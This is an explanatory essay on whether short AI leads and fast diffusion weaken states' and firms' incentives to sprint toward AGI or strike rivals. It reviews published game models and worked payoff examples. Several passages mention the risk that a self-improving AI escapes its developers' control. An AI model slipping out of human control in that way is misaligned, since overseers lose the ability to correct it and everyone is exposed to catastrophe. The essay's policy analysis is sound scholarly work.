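# Do short AI leads and fast diffusion weaken the incentive to move first?

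## The argument that a short lead is worth little

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to reach some level of artificial intelligence first. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Most writers on the subject mean the United States and China, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete in much the same way within one country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three linked beliefs became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

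Critics of this outlook argue that rivals copy one another quickly. If the leader is only months ahead and rivals soon catch up, being first may not be worth the risks of getting there. The dispute is about the *first-mover incentive*, which is the expected gain from acting before a rival, minus the cost and risk of acting.

### Terms

Suppose that developer A trains a model in January that can do a junior programmer's job, and developer B trains an equally capable one in July. A's *lead* is the time between the two, six months. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the two developers' models on a single date. In March, for example, A's model might write whole programs while B's can only finish a line that a human has begun. The same lead produces a larger gap when progress is faster.

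*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, by any route. If B builds its July model partly by reading A's papers, that is diffusion. Diffusion also includes *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a smaller "student" model that learns selected skills from a "teacher" model's answers but doesn't gain the teacher's full ability. Other capabilities spread with the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (*open weights*), and spies may steal weights that a developer keeps secret. A *fast follower* is a developer that stays close behind the leader at lower cost by using what the leader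 has shown or released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind keeps pace with less effort because the rider in front blocks the wind.

*Sprinting* means speeding up one's own AI development to be first, at the expense of safety or other goals. A would be sprinting if it skipped two months of safety tests to release before B. *Striking* means sabotaging or attacking a rival's project to delay or stop it. B's government would be striking if it planted malware in A's data centre or fired a missile at it. Companies and states can both sprint, but the strikes that worry strategists are those by states.

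*Conversion time* is the time needed to turn an AI capability into military or economic power, such as the years between a model designing a better drone and an air force flying ten thousand of them. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014, is superiority great enough to dominate all rivals. A state would have one if it could disarm every other state, nuclear forces included, without serious losses of its own. A *fast takeoff* is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. For example, a laboratory's models might go from average programmers in spring to better than any human researcher by autumn.

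### The premises, and what follows from each

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The leader is only months ahead.
2. Rivals catch up by distillation, open weights and theft, and they keep doing so when the leader speeds up.
3. Power over a rival comes from being far ahead of it, not slightly ahead.
4. Converting a new capability into power takes longer than the lead lasts.

The argument is supposed to show that neither sprinting nor striking gains enough to be worthwhile, but these two conclusions rest on different premises.

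Short leads alone don't prove that the incentive to move first is weak. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, who saw a US lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry: "So really, every month counts." Whoever holds a narrow lead has reason to move faster, unless the lead is worthless or moving faster does not widen it.

Either of these arguments is enough to make the case against sprinting. If rivals copy so quickly that they speed up along with the leader, a sprint adds no months to the lead. If it does add months, but too few to build an arsenal or an industry, the speed of copying hardly matters. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre address the difficulty of converting a lead by separating the race to innovate from the races to bring AI into national security organisations and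 into the economy. A state that leads in innovation could still trail in putting AI to use.

The incentive to strike is different, because the state most tempted to strike is usually the one behind, which fears what the leader will do with its lead. That fear is unfounded if a slightly superior rival cannot dominate anyone before the laggard catches up, so this part of the argument depends on the premises about wide gaps and slow conversion. Diffusion also weakens the incentive to strike, because a state that can copy its rival's models has less reason to bomb the data centre they come from.

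However, the premise that only a wide gap brings power can also give a leader a reason to strike a follower. If rivals close every gap that opens by itself, wrecking their projects is one way to get a wide one. To argue against such a strike, the critic has to rely on the harm it would bring the leader, above all through retaliation, and on the follower's ability to rebuild from what others have released.

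The slow conversion of an AI lead into power will not restrain a state that believes its rival is weeks from dominance. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a state might strike even if it expected to win the race, to push its chance of losing as close to zero as possible.

### Level 30 against level 15

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the argument most precisely in *Against racing to AGI*. They ask whether racing serves a state's own interest, focusing on the United States. They oppose a view with four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls it while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other state is racing or will be. In the first half of the paper, they grant all four and argue that racing would still raise the risk of catastrophe through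 loss of control over AI, misuse or preventive war. They then examine the assumption about decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, with today's best AI at level 1. Advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N that lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone with weaker systems, including those at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a level exists. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but if progress is continuous enough, it could not dominate a rival at level 29. Reaching a given level first would then not give a state a decisive advantage.

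Whether a six-month lead is small or large depends on how fast developers climb levels, which the example doesn't specify. If they climb one level every three months, the leader is two levels ahead. At one level a week, the leader is about 26 levels ahead, well past the fifteen in the example.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the gap between leader and followers to stay narrow. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, and followers can distil the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think theft is a stronger reason, because a state that can steal a model's weights, and has the skill to run and improve the model, will not fall far behind. On a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out the top-priority operations of well-resourced states, observers generally place AI companies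 at two or three. The two think no fix taking only a few months would raise the companies to four or five.

Their last reason is sabotage. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance would have strong incentives to attack, and such attacks would stop the leader from extending its lead. This may well be right, but it is in tension with the other half of the case against moving first, the argument against striking. If the threat of attack keeps gaps narrow, then striking does gain something, so a critic who wants to discourage both sprinting and striking cannot rely heavily on the sabotage argument.

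Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of these considerations conclusive. Better algorithms might help to find still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" could produce substantial leads. They reply that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that an explosion makes losing control more likely. This gives a state good reason to fear winning, but it does not show that the gap would stay narrow, and it will not satisfy a government confident of controlling its systems. Their conclusion is also modest. They lower the expected value of racing while others hold back, but only to the level of mutual restraint, and they decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

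### Leaky knowledge

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the website Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue for dropping the idea of an AI race. Their first argument is that military AI keeps accumulating with no finish line, whereas the race to the Moon ended when somebody planted a flag there. A state could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening to annihilate it. Arbel and Tokson write that politicians should admit this publicly if it is what they mean by winning.

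They also argue that diffusion is fast because knowledge is "leaky", so a leader who accelerates often pulls its competitors along. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach could work at scale, and competitors could then put their effort into something they knew was possible. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. On this account, a leader's success helps its competitors even if nobody steals its work or distils its models.

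The example shows how fast a good follower can move, but it doesn't show that racing ahead is self-defeating. For that, each month the leader gains would have to bring the follower forward by about a month as well. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be roughly twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones, so the effect is large but a lag remains. How much followers gain from the leader can also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation may be widening the lag again.

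Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies did not leak. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips, have lasted for decades. The two attribute this to industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing know-how that nobody can write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public interfaces and the hiring of researchers. This contrast holds for algorithms but is weaker for the chips and power stations that run them, and they recommend building both as a way the United States might sustain a lead.

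They expect companies to gain even less from being first. Users switch models for cost and convenience, the labs' leaderboard rankings change from month to month, and AI products have few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. They acknowledge that durable advantages might still emerge and that there are strong arguments on both sides.

### The case that the first to arrive wins for good

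Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress and would give the leader a military advantage similar to the coalition's.

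He thus accepts that power comes from being far ahead, but argues that a short lead can put a state far ahead. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, he writes, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because months might separate systems of roughly human ability from much superior ones. He also argues that turning this lead into military power might not take long, because the first superintelligences might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before anyone has deployed these systems widely or built new weapons.

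Opponents find this argument too hasty. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Both sides can cite Iraq, where beating an army took days but years of effort failed to impose a political order. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. According to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on AI and deterrence, states will keep fearing nuclear reprisal, however good their AI, unless AI undermines deterrence itself. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, with sensors that find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that disable warheads. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network and are hard to reach by cyberattack. Both positions on this point are conjecture, because no one has evidence about weapons that do not exist.

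Aschenbrenner agrees with the critics almost entirely about diffusion. He thinks that China could steal the key algorithms, or the weights of an AI that does AI research, and start its own intelligence explosion. He concludes that the United States must lock down its laboratories. He is also uncomfortable with a narrow lead, because a state two months ahead would have no time to pause for safety, whereas a state two years ahead could use part of its lead to get safety right. He also foresees strikes, since every state would have a large incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy gained a permanent lead.

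David Tan gives a similar account without recommending the race. In the Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), he argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears even more that the other will get it first. During the Cold War, he writes, each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had more than almost no time to act with impunity. He expects an AGI to improve itself at machine speed while sabotaging the rival's project, so that the gap widens exponentially and the loser can no longer retaliate. Each side then has reason to deploy first, even if its system isn't ready. In the formal model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sharing the prize weakens that pressure. The critics believe diffusion has a similar effect, whether or not the winner agrees to share. *The Nuclear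 Fallacy*, however, largely assumes that the winner's victory would be total, and it offers no evidence that the gap would widen exponentially.

Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* traces such disagreements over strategy to beliefs about pace. People who expect a sudden breakthrough think the first to reach it gains an overwhelming advantage, while those who expect gradual improvement think adapting well matters more. Arbel and Tokson belong to the second group. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improving AI, and rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Aschenbrenner and Tan expect the leader to be out of reach by then. Both camps can accept that today's leads last months and that secrets leak. They disagree about whether a lead of months can become a *lasting lead*, one that followers cannot close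 because the leader pulls ahead faster than they can catch up.

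## Game models of racing when rivals can imitate

Diffusion shrinks the prize for winning a race, because imitation by rivals shortens the winner's advantage. It also keeps competitors close together, which gives each of them a better chance of changing the result by trying harder. Critics of racing rely on the first effect and tend to leave out the second. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can treat the two effects separately. Economists built the earliest of these models in the 1980s for firms competing over patents, and researchers have since adapted them to AI.

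### A smaller prize

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, modeled two firms that could each develop the same innovation, at a cost that falls the longer they wait. Once one firm has the innovation, the other may be able to license or copy it. Katz and Shapiro distinguish two reasons for a firm to develop it: the firm may be better off than if nobody had the innovation, and it may be better off than if its rival had developed it first. Imitation weakens the second reason, and if copying is easy enough, the firm would rather its rival went first.

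Suppose that development costs 30 and the market is worth 100. If nobody can copy the product, the innovator nets 70 and its rival gets nothing, so both firms hurry to be first. If copying is free and instant and the two firms split the market evenly, the innovator nets 20 and the imitator nets 50. Each firm would then prefer that the other went first, so the race becomes a waiting game. One of them will probably move eventually, since 20 is better than nothing, but later than in a race. With these numbers, the firms switch from racing to waiting when the imitator would get more than 35.

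Game models in which rivals can imitate offer the strongest theoretical support for the view that diffusion weakens the incentive to move first. Their argument applies fully only if the follower ends up better off than the leader. An AI company whose rivals need six months to copy it can sell for six months without competing against those copies, and a state may fear being second even for a short time. In such cases, imitation makes the race less intense but doesn't lead each side to wait for the other to move first.

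*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies similar reasoning to states. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology after its rival has built it. The advantage of being first is therefore A minus B. If A is 100, faster diffusion that raises B from 10 to 70 reduces this advantage from 90 to 30.

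Abraham and colleagues find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the perceived costs are higher than the first-mover advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Diffusion that raises B therefore favours restraint. However, the model leaves out diffusion that would let the second country catch up and overtake, because that country can adopt its rival's AGI but never builds its own.

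### Does cutting the prize from 4 to 3 end the race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also model the choice between racing and restraint as a game, and they revise its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The game is the same for both states, so the table gives only one state's payoffs.

| Outcome for a state | View of those who favour racing | After counting the risks | After shrinking the prize | After adding cooperation |
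|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the risks of a race lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but racing is still the better choice in each case.

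Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because distillation, theft and sabotage make a decisive advantage less likely. They conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both yield 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A state that sees any chance of its rival racing therefore still has reason to race.

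Any further cut in the payoff from racing alone changes the game. At 2.9, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual racing also remains stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back. This is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. At 2.9, a state should hold back only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will. At 2, it needs to be at least 50% sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead reach a stag hunt by raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The confidence required is then one third.

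According to the paper, readers should rely only on the order of the numbers, so these percentages are only illustrations. But the tie at 3 is a claim about order, and if it holds, the smaller prize alone does not make restraint stable.

If its rival races, a state gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint, however far the payoff of racing alone falls. Diffusion should raise that 0, because a state that can steal or distil its rival's models does not end up with nothing, unless the rival uses its lead to dominate it first. If the payoff of 0 rose above 1, restraint would never be worse than racing, even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave it at 0 throughout, so their tables understate how much, by their own argument, imitation could weaken the incentive to race.

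### Closer rivals

The patent-race models of the 1980s show how the gap between rivals affects a race when the prize stays the same. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models firms that become more likely to make a discovery as they gain experience, and that can see each other's progress. If the firm behind cannot overtake, even a tiny head start ends the contest. The follower gives up because the leader can match anything it does, and the leader can then proceed at the pace of a monopolist.

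Competition stays intense if the firm behind can leapfrog the leader, for example by pulling ahead before the leader notices or by making a breakthrough at an intermediate stage. Imitation also lets laggards rejoin a race. On this account, a world without diffusion might have less racing, because followers would drop out and the leader could slow down.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck. Two competitors must complete a series of stages, and the first to finish them all wins a fixed prize. A competitor who puts in more effort is likely to finish the next stage sooner. Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows because their effort is then more likely to decide who wins.

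*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds safety to the race, in a model that accounts for both how close the rivals are and how large the prize is. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it thinks the rival's victory would be.

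When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it. To overtake, the follower must set its safety level below the leader's by at least the gap in their capabilities. If enmity is high, the follower will accept a lot of danger to avoid losing. The leader's safety level is therefore the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

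With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If diffusion halves the enmity by making losing less bad, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. But if diffusion also halves the gap, the two effects cancel out, and safety returns to 0.3 and the chance of disaster to 70%.

### The dangerous distance

Competitors can take more risks when one trails than when they are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the shared risk rises as the laggard catches up. If they are very hostile and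 the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls as it catches up, because a laggard within reach of the leader knows it can win, but only by taking risks it would not need to take if the two were level.

The same pattern appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models when states would agree to stop and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Two co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 minus W, the *winner's advantage*. W runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. It reflects hostility between the states, benefits that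 spill over to the loser, and how quickly winning turns into military power. Fast diffusion and slow conversion into military power therefore both lower W.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which costs both states C. A state that pauses avoids this danger but gives its rival a better chance of winning. The paper derives how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. If two states are evenly matched, small differences in capability largely decide who wins (an uncertainty setting of 0.1), and the winner takes everything, then racing is the only stable outcome until C exceeds about 1.6, meaning that a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's share, W, falls to 0.7, this threshold falls to about 0.8, so a smaller prize makes pausing easier, as critics of racing expect.

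Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck, but their formulas put the peak at a small distance from parity. When the winner takes everything, the limit on C rises from 1.6 at parity to about 3.1 when one state is 0.13 ahead, then falls to zero by a gap of 0.3. Cutting corners adds 0.15 to a racing state's effective capability, so a laggard 0.13 behind can just overtake a leader that pauses. A leader 0.3 ahead can pause and stay ahead even if the laggard keeps racing.

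Suppose diffusion lowers the prize W from 1 to 0.7 but also narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.13. Before diffusion, the leader would have paused however harmful a disaster would be. Afterwards, both states race unless C exceeds about 1.9, because the narrower gap matters more than the smaller prize. If the gap had been 0.13 throughout, the smaller prize would have lowered the level of C above which they stop racing from 3.1 to 1.9. Diffusion is therefore most likely to discourage racing when rivals are already close, and most likely to start a race when it brings a distant follower close to the leader.

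In the model, each state chooses only once, and the race ends as soon as anyone develops superintelligence, so the loser cannot build its own system later. Roussel and colleagues list both as limitations. A follower that developed superintelligence six months later would limit what the winner could do, but it might also add a new chance of disaster.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

Many people assume that a bad enough disaster would make competitors careful. Tan builds a model in which it does not. Two states can each deploy an AGI of value V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D, whichever of them deployed. If it is safe, the follower receives a share S of the value and the leader keeps the rest. The payoffs are:

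- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not a state leads, so it cancels out when the state compares its payoffs. Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

For example, suppose I is 10, deployment is 80% safe, a disaster causes a loss of 200, and the follower gets nothing. A state will deploy once the AGI's value, V, exceeds 12.5, because it would rather lead than follow. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the *suicide region*, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster caused a loss of 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 262.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5.

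Diffusion enters this model through S, the follower's share of the value. If S is 30%, states wait until V exceeds about 31, but the leader would not expect to gain until V exceeded 89. The suicide region closes only when S reaches (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), here 44%. This threshold approaches one half as disasters get worse. Tan proposes to reach the threshold with *windfall clauses*, agreements that oblige the winner to share its gains. Fast copying would be enough only if it left the follower almost as well off as the leader. A rival that expected to get a fifth of the benefits a few months late would still have strong reasons to go first.

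D cancels because Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys now and at the same risk, rather than with a world in which both states wait. If the rival would have waited and made its system safer, deploying first would add to the danger and D would not cancel. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues look at the choice before it begins. His result therefore applies to states that no longer expect each other to hold back, and it does not explain how they lost that expectation.

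Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The cost of disaster, D, then matters to the comparison again and gives the state a reason to hurry. If the state thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70%, deploying first reduces the expected cost of disaster by 20, twice the cost of the investment. This is true even if the two would share the prize equally. Imitation does not weaken this motive, which Tan attributes to the heads of several AI companies. It may strengthen the motive if copying lets a developer with poor safety practices get close to the frontier.

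### Leads that rivals cannot see

A company can also build up a lead before its rivals have anything to copy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves, but if both improve equally, both earn more.

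Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing*, in which both firms always advance at full speed, with *pacing*, in which two firms that are tied advance no faster than safety does. If one firm is ahead, pacing can require it to slow down or stop while the other catches up. When the risk of disaster is low, firms cannot sustain pacing permanently. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable, and at high risk, pacing is stable but racing is not. For example, the boundaries between these ranges are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time if safety moves at half the maximum speed, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

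This complicates the idea that close rivals race harder. In Harris and Vickers's model, competitors had a fixed prize and no shared disaster to fear. Firms that can observe and respond to each other may find it easier to hold back when they are level, since neither has to give up a lead. The firms also have a reason to race apart from being first, because better AI earns them more money even if the rival's improves just as much. At low risk, they would therefore race even if the advantage of leading were small.

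Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems. In an extension of the model, each new system stays secret for a fixed time before release, and it earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release. A firm that has promised to develop no faster than safety advances can therefore develop at full speed during the delay without being seen. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival then starts to race too, but neither firm can exceed the maximum speed, so the gap never closes. Pacing fails at low risk even if the delay is very short, survives at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough, and survives at high risk however long the delay is.

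The hidden lead lasts because firms in this model cannot imitate each other, so a firm's capability depends only on its own work. If the rival could distil the secret system once it was released, the three-month advantage would shrink, and so would the incentive to cheat. Distillation would not reach newer systems that the cheat had not yet released, but theft could. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased systems, which would shorten the delay without giving the technology away. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they model firms that care only about profit.

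### A sprint in numbers

The incentive to sprint depends on both the size of the prize and the closeness of the race. The gain from a sprint is the increase in the chance of being first, multiplied by the value of being first. A sprint is worthwhile if this gain exceeds its cost.

Suppose a sprint raises a developer's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, but its expense and added danger together amount to a loss of 20. Each month in the lead is worth 5. A six-month lead is then worth 30, so the sprint brings an expected gain of 30% of that, or 9, and a net loss of 11. A 24-month lead is worth 120, so the expected gain is 36 and the net gain is 16. With these numbers, sprinting is worthwhile only if the lead will last more than about 13 months. The developer could be a company or a state, as long as it can put a value on each month in the lead.

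If both sides face the same choice and their sprints cancel out, the prospect of a 24-month lead leads both to sprint. Each loses 20 and neither improves its chances, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the lead would last only six months, neither has a reason to sprint. The critics' argument is strongest in this case, because fast imitation spares both sides a wasteful race.

But the 30 points depend on how close the race is. Sprinting might raise a developer's chance of being first by only 10 points against a distant rival, but by 40 against a close one. If diffusion shortens the lead from 24 months to six and raises the effect of a sprint from 10 points to 40, the yield is 12 in both cases, because the prize falls to a quarter of its former value while the sprint's effect on the chance of winning it quadruples.

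The result changes much more if a short lead might become a lasting one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and a lasting lead would be worth an extra 1,000. Being first is then worth 130 on average, with 30 coming from the six-month lead and 100 from the chance of keeping it. The sprint yields 39, or 19 after subtracting its cost, which is more than it gained with a certain lead of 24 months. A 4% chance would be enough to justify the cost. So a developer can have good reason to sprint even if it agrees that its lead will almost certainly vanish within six months.

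The answer is sensitive to the numbers, especially the extra value of a lasting lead. If that were 200 instead of 1,000, the probability of a lasting lead would have to be at least about 18% for the sprint to be worthwhile. If the danger of losing control of a rapidly self-improving AI raised the cost of the sprint from 20 to 40, a yield of 39 would no longer cover it.

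## Bargaining models and crisis exercises on striking first

A strike, like a sprint, improves a state's chances against a rival, but it may also start a war between nuclear powers. Political scientists studied why states take such risks long before AI became a concern, and one of their models deals directly with the spread of a new military technology.

### Why states fight before they have lost anything

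War destroys wealth, so two states that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) traced some wars to a *commitment problem* that prevents such agreements. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise. Its rival may prefer to fight a *preventive war* now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon wrote that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger" (quoted in Bas and Coe, *Arms Diffusion and War*, 2012).

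As a rule of thumb, a state gains from a preventive war if the power it would otherwise expect to lose outweighs the losses from fighting. The expected loss of power depends on how far power would shift, how likely the shift is and how long it would last. Critics of racing base their argument on duration. A shift that lasts six months does about a twentieth as much damage as an equal shift that lasts ten years.

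Bas and Coe add the spread of a new weapon to this reasoning. In their model, two states bargain in every period (here, a year) over a stake worth 1 a year. Either can go to war, which settles the matter for good: the winner takes the whole stake from then on, and both sides bear the costs of the war every year. State A has the weapon and state B does not. Each year B has a chance λ of acquiring it, through its own research or by spying, and A is then less likely to win a war. B can offer A the entire stake in the meantime, but it cannot commit itself to such generosity once it has the weapon. A therefore goes to war if

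p − a + kλ(p − q) > 1 + kλ(a + b)

Here p is A's chance of winning while it alone has the weapon, q is A's chance once both have it, and a and b are the yearly costs of war to A and B. The factor k is δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a state gives to next year relative to this one.

Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war now and a 50% chance later, war costs each side 0.1 a year, and δ is 0.9. War then gives A 0.8 a year. Peace gives it 1 a year until B has the weapon and 0.6 a year afterwards, since B would rather fight than concede more. A does better by attacking if λ exceeds about 11%, so it would attack a rival that it expected to take five years to get the weapon but not one that it expected to take 20. If the shift in A's chance of winning were smaller than the combined cost of war, here 0.2, A would not attack even if B were certain to get the weapon next year.

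In this model, faster diffusion makes war more likely, the opposite of what critics of racing expect. The critics usually have in mind an attack by the laggard, but state A is a leader that fears losing its monopoly, and it has more reason to fight the sooner it expects that loss. A government with the best AI could reason the same way about a rival that is catching up quickly.

The result depends on war permanently ending diffusion. Bombing a data centre would not do that, because the follower could rebuild it or obtain a model from a third country. Bas and Coe leave out limited attacks for simplicity, but note that a state might have to repeat them, which would add to the cost. A leader whose methods had already spread widely would have to keep bombing.

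### Waiting, hiding and striking early

Diffusion usually becomes more likely as the follower makes progress. In the version of Bas and Coe's model where λ rises to reflect this, the leader does best to put off the costs of war until the follower is close to success. The leader then risks losing its chance to attack if the follower succeeds sooner than expected. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to protect its nuclear monopoly.

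The follower therefore has good reason to hide its progress. If the leader can see every step, it can strike just before the last one. A leader that sees none of them doesn't know when the last step will come, and the danger on any one date may seem too small to justify a war. This applies well to AI because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments cannot count AI as they count missiles and can measure its capabilities only roughly.

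Nobody has superintelligence yet, so the case closest to the present is one in which neither state has the new weapon. Even then, a state may attack if it expects the balance of power to shift against it. It has more reason to attack if it expects a war later anyway, because it gives up less peace by fighting now. Bas and Coe use this to explain the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel, Egypt and others fought before any of them had a nuclear weapon it could deliver. They acknowledge that the historical work linking that war to Israel's nuclear programme is controversial.

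The prospect of catching up quickly thus offers a laggard in AI only limited reassurance. A leader that expects to lose its monopoly in six months has a reason to use it before then. If the laggard foresees this, it has a reason to strike before the leader gains that monopoly. But the leader is tempted only if its new AI would let it win a war with acceptable losses, which is doubtful between nuclear powers.

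### A strike in numbers

Suppose a state expects to trail its rival for six months and lose 5 units of value a month. It also sees some chance that the rival's lead will become lasting, in which case the state would be permanently subordinate and lose another 1,000. If it struck, it would start a war and lose 200.

If the state does nothing, it expects to lose 30 plus 1,000 times the chance of a lasting lead. If it strikes, it loses 200 from the strike itself. A strike that is certain to work removes the whole expected loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a lasting lead exceeds 17%. A strike that works half the time removes half of the expected loss, so the chance has to exceed 37%. If the lead were sure to end after six months, the state would lose 200 by striking to avoid a loss of 30.

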